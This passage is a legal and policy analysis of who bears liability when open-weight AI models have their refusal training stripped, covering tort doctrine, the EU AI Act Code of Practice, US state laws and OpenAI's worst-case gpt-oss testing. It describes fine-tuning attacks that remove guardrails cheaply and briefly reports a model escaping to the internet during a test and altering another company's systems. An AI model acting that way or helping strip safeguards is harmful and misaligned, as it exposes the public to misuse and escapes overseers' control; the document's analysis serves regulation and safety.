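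Publishing weights goes further than storing them carelessly, because nobody has to steal them. But language models have many lawful uses, whereas anthrax has few outside a laboratory. *Stevens* would therefore be most persuasive against a developer whose stripped model gives real help with biological weapons. A model that only writes better phishing emails is closer to the car on the dealer's lot.

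### Breach

The jury then decides whether the developer acted as a reasonably careful developer would have. It can consider how likely and serious the harm was, what precautions were available, and what the public gained from the release.

A plaintiff suing in negligence may not have to identify a safer alternative design, because the careless act can be the release itself. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid took a similar view in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball, saying that people should not play cricket on a ground where it is too dangerous however carefully they play.

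This argument has limits because very few models are too harmful for anyone to use, and the Restatement allows judges to keep a claim from the jury when the only complaint is that a company made the product at all. A plaintiff would do better to challenge a particular release decision, such as publishing the weights of a model with strong biological abilities without first testing a copy with its guardrails removed.

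### Cause, and the attacker's own crime

The plaintiff must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, and this may be the hardest step. A company that hosts a model can log what people ask it, but when weights can be downloaded, the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Under a negligence rule, though, they must weigh that advantage against the greater chance that a jury will find the release careless.

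The plaintiff must show that the attack wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness, not just that the model helped. If the plaintiff complains of poor refusal training but the attacker used a stripped copy, good refusal training would have been removed too, so the poor training didn't cause the attack. The plaintiff has to find fault with something that stripping doesn't remove, such as a failure to filter dangerous material out of the training data, or the decision to release the weights. A plaintiff who blames a lack of testing must also show that the tests would have led the developer to act differently.

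Courts sometimes relax these requirements. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that some acts are negligent because they make a particular kind of accident more likely. If that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

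The developer would next argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. That argument largely fails under section 449 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which a crime doesn't relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime made the defendant's conduct negligent. A developer whose release was negligent because it would help attackers therefore can't treat the attack as an unrelated event.

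Under New York's rule in *Robinson*, by contrast, foreseeability didn't matter once someone had deliberately destroyed a safety device. A developer sued in New York would surely argue that *Robinson* should protect it from a negligence claim too.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm no matter how careful it had been. A court would therefore give the developer no credit for guardrails as evidence of care, though a guardrail that prevented harm would still save the developer money.

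Gabriel Weil, a law professor, favours this approach for advanced AI. As Ramakrishnan describes the argument, a negligence claim depends on showing that the developer failed to take a precaution, but some dangerous behaviour comes from properties of AI that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. In those cases, a court could not identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil also argues that AI systems are so opaque that plaintiffs will struggle to prove that better testing would have prevented their injuries.

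The first point applies quite well to removable guardrails. If no one can make refusals permanent, a court can hardly blame a developer for failing to do so. Ramakrishnan answers, as in the cricket case, that going ahead despite a large remaining risk can itself be unreasonable. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

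Weil's rule would also require a change in existing law. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but generally on people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell or distribute them. The Restatement (Third) also excludes activities in common use, and releasing capable models is becoming more common. Both obstacles are reasons to doubt that courts will adopt the rule, but they don't suggest that it is wrong, because a legislature could remove them.

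### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability for misuse would cover far too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer helped make the theft possible, but few people would think it should pay just for releasing a model that teaches well.

In another of his examples, a developer gives a university a copy of its model's weights, and the university carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. A patient then receives a wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable too, unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless. If developers had to pay in such cases, they might stop sharing models for valuable work.

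The example is convincing for customisers with a known purpose and some expertise. It is less helpful to a developer that chooses to publish a model's weights for everyone rather than select recipients, because that developer has reason to expect some people to strip its guardrails.

The risk of a general-purpose model is also very hard for insurers to price. They can estimate what might go wrong with software that only reads X-rays, but people can misuse or modify a general-purpose model in many more ways. The California Supreme Court cited a similar problem in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) when it refused to hold makers of sound component parts liable for defects in other companies' finished products.

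Developers also don't receive all the benefits of their models, so if they had to pay for every harm, they would have a reason to make models refuse many requests that are useful and almost always innocent. Weil proposes that governments subsidise beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't remove the incentive to block a particular useful answer.

His final argument concerns harm too large for the developer to pay for. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion of damage, and a choice of three safety regimes. The first three columns below give his figures, and the other two follow from them.

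| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. But the developer can't lose more than the $5 billion it has, so under strict liability the basic regime costs it the least.

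Under negligence, the result depends on what the court accepts as reasonable care. If the court requires the advanced regime, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than an expected cost of $60 million. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer saves money by keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan believes that negligence creates a significant incentive to adopt either of the better regimes. On these numbers, though, the incentive is large enough only for the advanced regime, unless the developer also cares about its reputation or has other reasons to avoid disaster.

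In this example, if a court accepted the basic regime as reasonable care, the developer would have no legal incentive to spend more. Giving full credit for refusal training that anyone can remove could have the same effect.

Ramakrishnan doesn't say how far developers should be liable for foreseeable misuse or modification. He thinks judges may need to narrow the duty of care or dismiss weak claims early, but also that liability shouldn't be minimal. His article is a good argument for using negligence as the framework, but it leaves largely open how to treat models whose guardrails have been stripped.

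### Whether free release should earn immunity

In a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that liability should apply to applications designed for particular customers and not to the underlying models. This has some appeal, because whoever builds a medical chatbot knows far more about its patients than the developer of the underlying model does. In 2023 Stanford HAI, a research institute, warned that liability for downstream harm would fall disproportionately on open developers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly criticises state proposals to extend liability for misuse and modification.

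Ng's rule would work reasonably well for the law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts, but it works badly when an attacker runs a stripped model at home, because there is no application company to sue. The victim would bear the whole loss unless the attacker was caught and had money. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should have no liability for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

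Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that developers who give a model away must still take care, though Choi accepts that free releases can be generous and very useful. Some people assume that giving a model away should protect the developer, an idea Choi traces to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code to donated food and blood. The common law gave donors no special treatment, but legislatures later created limited safe harbours for them.

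Choi also explains that open-source programmers have rarely faced such suits because their work is often unpaid and anonymous, with many contributors. Most major open-weight models come from named companies, so anonymity is more likely to protect the people who strip guardrails than the developers who release the models.

The public benefits of a free release don't remove the developer's duty of care, but they count when the jury decides whether releasing the model was reasonable. A legislature could give some developers more protection. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes a narrow safe harbour, with strict conditions, for genuine non-commercial research, and would otherwise hold open and closed developers to the same standards.

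Contracts can't settle the matter either, because a disclaimer in a model's licence wouldn't bind the victims of a stripped model. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks tort law probably already applies to AI and suggests that companies and their customers divide the risk by contract. A reader replied that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer, and victims of stripped models are in the same position.

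### The misuse defence in Raine

The closest test so far is *Raine v. OpenAI*, although it concerns a hosted chatbot. According to ThePrint, Adam Raine's family is suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said it had built guardrails into its models and tested them thoroughly before and after release. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied causing the death and said ChatGPT had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

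OpenAI can cite the referrals as proof that the guardrail worked, while the family can argue that the system should have done more than repeat its advice after detecting danger 100 times.

In a case about a stripped model, the developer could show that someone deliberately removed the guardrail, which is clearer misuse than talking to a chatbot. But OpenAI's misuse defence accuses the person who died of breaking the rules, and the victim of an attack with a stripped model has broken none. The developer would have to blame the attacker instead, and section 449 makes that difficult if the risk of such an attack is what made the release careless.

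No ruling on the misuse defence in *Raine* appears to have come out yet. In February 2026, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with at least eight other suits. Other cases are also at an early stage:

- In April, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The ruling was about overlapping proceedings, not guardrails.
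- OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises its argument that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.
- Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

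A court can do more about misuse of a hosted model than of a downloaded one, as a lawsuit against OpenAI shows. A woman sued the company in April, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept his account closed and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. If he had been running a downloaded model, its developer would have had no account to close and no logs to produce.

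### What a removable guardrail proves about care

A developer can plausibly argue that refusal training shows reasonable care even though users can remove it, since the training costs money and protects people who use the model as shipped. Negligence law does not require perfect precautions, and a jury would probably think better of this developer than of one that released a similar model with no guardrails.

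The plaintiff can use the same guardrail to prove that the developer knew about the danger. A company trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents because it thinks the answers might help a poisoner. If it also knew how cheaply someone could strip out the guardrail, it knowingly relied on a precaution that would fail against a determined attacker. Ramakrishnan warns that a company's safety records can be evidence both that it took care and that it knew the risks. Evidence that it knew the risks can expose it to punitive damages, which courts may award for reckless indifference to other people's rights. That exposure may discourage testing.

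However, knowing about a risk is not negligence by itself. Every car manufacturer knows that some drivers will speed. Negligence depends on whether releasing the model was reasonable given what the developer knew. For a stripped model, the guardrail provides very little evidence about that, so the developer needs evidence about the model without its guardrails.

Suppose a developer removes the guardrails from its own model before release, finds that the stripped model adds little to what people can already download, and publishes the weights with those results. It knew that people would remove the guardrails and had a good reason to release the model anyway. A second developer tests only the shipped version and publishes the weights because the model refuses nearly every harmful request. It may have spent more on refusal training than the first developer, but it cannot rebut the claim that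 it ignored an obvious risk.

Whether a release is careless can also depend on its timing. Ramakrishnan suggests that once many models can carry out serious cyberattacks, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. A release that would have been careless a year earlier could then be reasonable with the same guardrails.

A guardrail deserves much more weight when the model hurts someone as shipped, but its failure may also count heavily against the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes that a jury should be able to infer negligence solely from a model's clearly flawed behaviour, such as encouraging a user's suicide. His proposal would do little for someone hurt by a model whose guardrails were stripped, because a model that answers a dangerous question after someone has removed its refusals is working as that person intended.

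## How rules on model release count removable guardrails

Rules on model release apply while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights, whereas courts usually judge a release after it has contributed to harm. The European Union's rules are the most demanding. They require a developer that relies on refusal training to justify publishing a very capable model to test that training against fine-tuning attacks. In the United States, California and New York mainly hold large developers to safety plans the developers write themselves, and the federal government's voluntary review reportedly excludes open-weight models.

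### The EU AI Act and its open-source exemption

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to defeat its guardrails, and must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

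These duties apply to both open-weight and closed models. Recital 110, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that it has no responsibility for guardrail removal.

The Act exempts some open-source developers from some of its paperwork, mainly technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption depends on a licence that lets people freely use, change and distribute the model, so Mistral's restriction on selling hosting of Large 4 could disqualify that model. More importantly, the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*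 shows that the guidance accompanying the Act makes the same distinction, applying its safety section to every developer of a systemic-risk model, whatever the licence.

Article 55 doesn't apply to models below the systemic-risk level, so this part of the Act doesn't stop a developer from publishing their weights without any refusal training. Most of the small models that people strip of guardrails and share fall below that level, since a model that runs comfortably on a laptop usually took far less computing power to train than models at that level.

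### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers can show that they meet Article 55 by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapter's English text is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that Mistral reportedly committed to the Code, but Meta announced that it would not sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

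Measure 5.1, the most important provision for removable guardrails, requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Developers must also take into account the model's "release and distribution strategy", so a guardrail that is good enough on a company's own servers may not be good enough in a model that users can download. Examples of safety measures include refusal training, output filters, filtered training data and holding back the weights at first.

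Other parts of the chapter deal with removal at different stages of the developer's assessment:

| Stage | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Consider the release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of risk |
| Measuring capability | Draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, using methods such as fine-tuning |
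| Testing guardrails | Test them under attack, as thoroughly as the developer's reliance on them warrants |
| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates the guardrails |
| Reporting to the regulator | Compare the risk with guardrails in place to the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out |

The last row comes close to requiring a measurement of the safety gap. Developers must also give evaluators access to the version with the fewest guardrails, such as an internal copy that never had refusal training. Evaluators of an open-weight model could remove the guardrails themselves, but using the developer's copy saves them work and avoids the loss of ability that some removal methods cause.

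### Whether the EU judges the stripped model

None of these provisions explicitly requires a regulator to judge an open-weight model as if its guardrails were gone, but together they come fairly close.

The rule on measuring capability probably has the most effect on how removable guardrails are counted. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune them, so a developer whose tests must match what that attacker can do has to fine-tune them too. The developer is then testing a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Testing only the released version would not meet this standard.

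Developers must also sort the most serious risks into tiers based on what the model is capable of. Since refusal training hardly affects capability, it shouldn't normally move a model into a lower tier. However, developers may add the model's "propensities" to the definition of a tier, and a strong tendency to refuse could count as one. Refusal training can also support an argument that a model in a high tier is safe enough to release.

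The more a developer relies on a guardrail, the more testing it needs. A developer that can show its model would pose an acceptable risk without guardrails has little reason to prove that they are durable. But if it admits that a stripped copy would be dangerous and cites the model's refusals to justify release, its case depends on those refusals surviving fine-tuning. On current evidence they won't, as the worst attacks overcame the safeguards of every model in TamperBench. So under the Code, properly applied, ordinary refusal training earns almost no credit towards publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Filtering the training data could earn more, at least for biology, because its effects have survived much heavier fine-tuning.

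However, a regulator could have trouble applying the Code this strictly, because it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust". The chapter doesn't specify how many fine-tuning steps a guardrail should withstand, or how much money the attacker has. The Code is more precise about the theft of weights, where the developer has to plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. It has no such description of someone trying to strip guardrails from a published model, so one developer could test against a hobbyist and another against a criminal group, and both could call their guardrails robust.

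The definition of a "model" generally includes versions with "limited or no" guardrails, which most naturally means versions that the developer makes. It is less clear whether the definition also covers a copy whose guardrails someone else strips after release. The answer may not matter much, since both versions will usually contain the same knowledge.

Another provision lets developers skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if a new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A company that wanted to use this route to publish the weights of a model similar to one it hosts would have to show that the release creates no materially different way to cause harm, and that no known difference in guardrails materially increases the risk. Downloaded weights come without the host's filters and account monitoring, so the release should fail both tests if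 the model is dangerous without them.

### What happens when a model fails in the EU

If the risk is unacceptable, a signatory must not release the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. No one can recall published weights, so an open-weight developer's decision to release is effectively final.

The developer makes that decision. The Commission's AI Office receives a report on the model but doesn't have to approve the model before release. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report before release and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable, but it can leave out the detailed test results and the description of the guardrails. The delay matters most for an open-weight model, which may have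 been copied thousands of times by the time anyone at the office reads the evidence.

Signatories must keep watching for problems after release, and the suggested methods include monitoring software repositories and public forums. An open-weight developer could use these methods to find copies of its model with the guardrails removed, ask platforms to take those copies down, and use what it learned to improve its next release.

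The Commission's AI Office can enforce these duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require developers to reduce risks, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, it does not appear to have publicly penalised anyone for releasing an open-weight model with weak guardrails, so it is still unclear how strictly it will interpret "sufficiently robust".

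The office also has to choose whom to scrutinize. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In their statement on the final text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and wanted many more technical staff for the office. Checking a claim about fine-tuning attacks takes specialists and computing power, and a regulator short of either will tend to accept the developer's own account.

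### The draft NIST guidance

The United States has no federal law comparable to Article 55. The closest thing to a federal standard for testing against misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (known as AI 800-1), a draft of voluntary technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

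NIST recommends that developers estimate how someone might misuse a model before they deploy it, and release it only once they have reduced the risk to a level they have decided to tolerate. Its approach to open weights is similar to the EU's. It recommends that developers consider how the form of release affects the risk, including the risk that people will modify the safeguards.

A developer that ignores the draft faces no direct consequences, but a plaintiff in a negligence case might cite it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The developer would reply, with some justification, that a voluntary draft is weak proof of industry custom.

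### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. They must also review the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy the model. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

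The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. It covers open weights because "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy.

SB 53 doesn't specify whether developers should assess a model with or without its guardrails. There is a good argument that "foreseeable" risks include those from copies stripped of guardrails, since researchers have published on removal for years. But each developer chooses its own methods, and the state can mainly punish it for failing to publish a framework, breaking the one it published or making misleading statements. A developer that promises to test a stripped copy must keep that promise, so in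 this respect it has slightly more legal exposure than a less careful competitor whose framework never mentions removal and may not commit it to such a test.

The ban on misleading statements may be more useful than the framework. Suppose a developer announced that its refusal training made an open-weight model safe from use in bioterrorism, while its own tests showed that the refusals disappeared after an hour of fine-tuning. The state could plausibly call that a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The developer would not be liable if it had made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

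New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If officials had applied that standard to open weights, they would almost certainly have had to decide whether a removable guardrail made a risk reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended law dropped the prohibition. It now resembles SB 53, with some differences:

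| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Much the same group |
| Usual deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

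Both states therefore require large developers to explain their guardrails but don't tell them how much weight to give removable ones. The thresholds also leave out many open-weight developers. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and a company with less than $500 million in revenue can publish a very capable model without writing a framework.

SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents in which someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modifies them without authorisation, and causes death or injury. This rule may not apply when someone strips the guardrails from an openly licensed model, because that person usually has permission to modify it. The developer would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, but that requirement covers only much larger disasters.

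Congress could override both laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for advanced AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so many state AI laws.

### The federal voluntary review

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the order's two main parts would have government departments develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before releasing them.

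The order left the details to a framework that the White House finished in August but did not publish. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the framework said it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. They also said it should not be read as restricting open models after release. During the 30 days, companies would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who used it.

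The exclusion may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at a meeting on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED report that the government was preparing to include them once they matched the leading models. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the framework was still secret. No public text since then appears to confirm the change, so outsiders can't tell which rule is in force.

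Exempting open-weight models from pre-release review is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. Review is most valuable when nobody can correct a mistake after release, as with open weights. Open models also catch up quickly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. If a government reviews a closed model in January, an unreviewed open model could have similar cyber abilities by the summer.

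Meta's Muse Spark models show how the framework could produce odd results. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test that an outside tester had set up wrongly, then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework as Axios described it, the decision to publish would exempt 1.2 from the review, even if it was just as capable as 1.1.

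The exclusion has some practical reasons behind it. The review relies on cooperation, which Chinese developers have little reason to offer, and Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If only American companies had to wait 30 days, their Chinese competitors would gain a small advantage. MacCarthy adds that Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies had campaigned for open models, mainly against possible restrictions on Chinese ones.

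If the government adds open-weight models, it will have to choose which version to test. Testing the model as shipped would measure its refusals, which matter little once the weights are public. The order's emphasis on measuring cyber capabilities suggests officials would want to see what the model can do without its refusals, but the tests are classified. It is also unclear what would follow a bad result. Participation is voluntary and the government has announced no penalty, although MacCarthy thinks companies cooperate partly because they fear export controls or some other intervention.

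### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI provided the clearest example of a developer judging its own model without guardrails when it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). To find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model, they removed its refusals and trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

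For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges that involve breaking into a practice system and finding a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered model with other open-weight models and o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in both fields. It might have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

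Under this procedure, OpenAI gave refusal training no credit when judging whether gpt-oss was safe to release. It still trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which protects people who use it as shipped. The procedure also went further than testing the model with its refusals removed, which would have shown only what the model already knew and not what a determined attacker could teach it.

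The attack was probably stronger than most real ones, since few criminals have OpenAI's staff and training methods. That makes the result more reassuring. But OpenAI chose the attacks and set the "High" threshold that the model had to stay below, and the tests used only 2025 methods.

Comparing a release with other open-weight models makes sense, because withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally dangerous one. But if every developer may go slightly beyond the best existing open model, a series of releases could add up to a large increase in danger without any one of them failing the test. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" threshold guards against this, provided the company doesn't raise it when a competitor passes it.

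### What other developers report

Few companies have publicly followed OpenAI's example. Mistral's advertised refusal rates for Large 4 describe only the model as shipped, and the tests that DeepSeek's new policy requires do not remove refusal training.

A developer may have done more than it has published. Signatories of the EU Code need only publish summaries of their reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove details that would weaken a guardrail or reveal commercial secrets. If Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk, Mistral could have tested it against fine-tuning attacks and told only the AI Office. Developers have good reason to keep some of this private, since a full account of a successful attack would help people repeat it.

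The headline result, though, gives attackers very little help. OpenAI published how its altered model compared with others but didn't release the altered model. Another developer could similarly report its model's capabilities after fine-tuning, the attacker's budget and the kinds of attack the developer tried. Without at least that information, a company choosing an open-weight model can see how often the model refuses requests at release, but not what its developer expected to happen afterwards.

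## Statutes that divide liability between developer and modifier

In the machine cases, judges decided after each accident whether an alteration had ended the maker's responsibility. Lawmakers can set a rule in advance, and for AI models they have tried or proposed three tests. A compute test depends on how much computing power the modifier used, a consequence test on how much more dangerous the modified model is, and a foreseeability test on whether the original developer should have expected the change.

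The choice of test matters a great deal when someone uses little compute to remove a model's refusals and adds no new knowledge to it. Under a compute test, this hardly counts as a change. A consequence test usually makes the modifier responsible, while a foreseeability test tends to leave responsibility with the original developer.

To compare them, suppose that a modifier downloads a capable open-weight model, spends $1,200 to remove its refusals (the reported cost for GLM-5.3) and uploads the stripped copy under a pseudonym. A stranger downloads the copy and uses its answers to injure someone.

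### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act accepts that people may fine-tune a model into a new one but doesn't specify when they become providers. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion", the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

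If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original developer used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for a model without it.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning a large model therefore takes more computing power than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. When a modifier fine-tunes the whole model, the number of weights cancels out, which leaves a simple fraction:

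share of original computing power ≈ fine-tuning data ÷ original training data

Qi and colleagues raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat to 50% by fine-tuning it on ten examples. Meta had trained the underlying model on about 2 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold would be about 667 billion tokens. If each example was 500 tokens long and the model went through the set ten times, the fine-tuning used 50,000 tokens.

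Even the heaviest attack described earlier falls well short. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 550 billion tokens and attacked them with about 300 million, or 0.05% of the original training. That attack was meant to teach the models biology they had never learned, a much bigger job than removing refusals.

The only figure available for GLM-5.3 is the price, $1,200. If a high-end chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, that pays for 600 hours, or about 8.6 × 10^20 calculations. At the same rate, reaching even the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk would cost about $4.6 million.

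| Modification | Amount used | EU threshold | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat | 50,000 tokens | 667 billion tokens | 13 million times |
| 10,000-step attack on a filtered model | 300 million tokens | 183 billion tokens | 600 times |
| Removing refusals from GLM-5.3 | 8.6 × 10^20 calculations | 3.3 × 10^24 calculations | 3,900 times |

Different assumptions about chips or example length would change these figures but not the conclusion. Some people also remove refusals without any training, by editing the weights directly.

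The high threshold makes sense for ordinary customisers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it spares the vast majority of people who build on existing models, such as a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts. They can still have other duties. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a company that builds an AI agent on someone else's model has to obtain the model's documentation and account for its known limitations when managing risk.

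But the person who strips a model on purpose gets the same exemption as the law firm. An official could try to avoid this result by pointing out that the one-third figure is only indicative, and that removing refusals from a dangerous model significantly changes its systemic risk. That is harder to argue under the FAQ, which describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they cross the threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

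Even if the official won, a hobbyist who gives away a stripped model might be exempt, because the AI Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who did count as a provider would have to notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risk they had just created on purpose, which a pseudonymous uploader seems unlikely to do.

The original developer of a model with systemic risk still has the release-stage duties described in the previous section. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including guardrail removal. The guidelines also prevent a developer from citing its guardrails to avoid the systemic-risk category. Guardrails count only after a model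 is in that category, as part of the developer's work to reduce the risk.

None of this determines who compensates an injured person. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the legal scholar Kontosis for the view that the Act, by focusing on models, leaves largely unresolved who is responsible for harm at the deployment stage.

### SB 1047's fine-tuning rule

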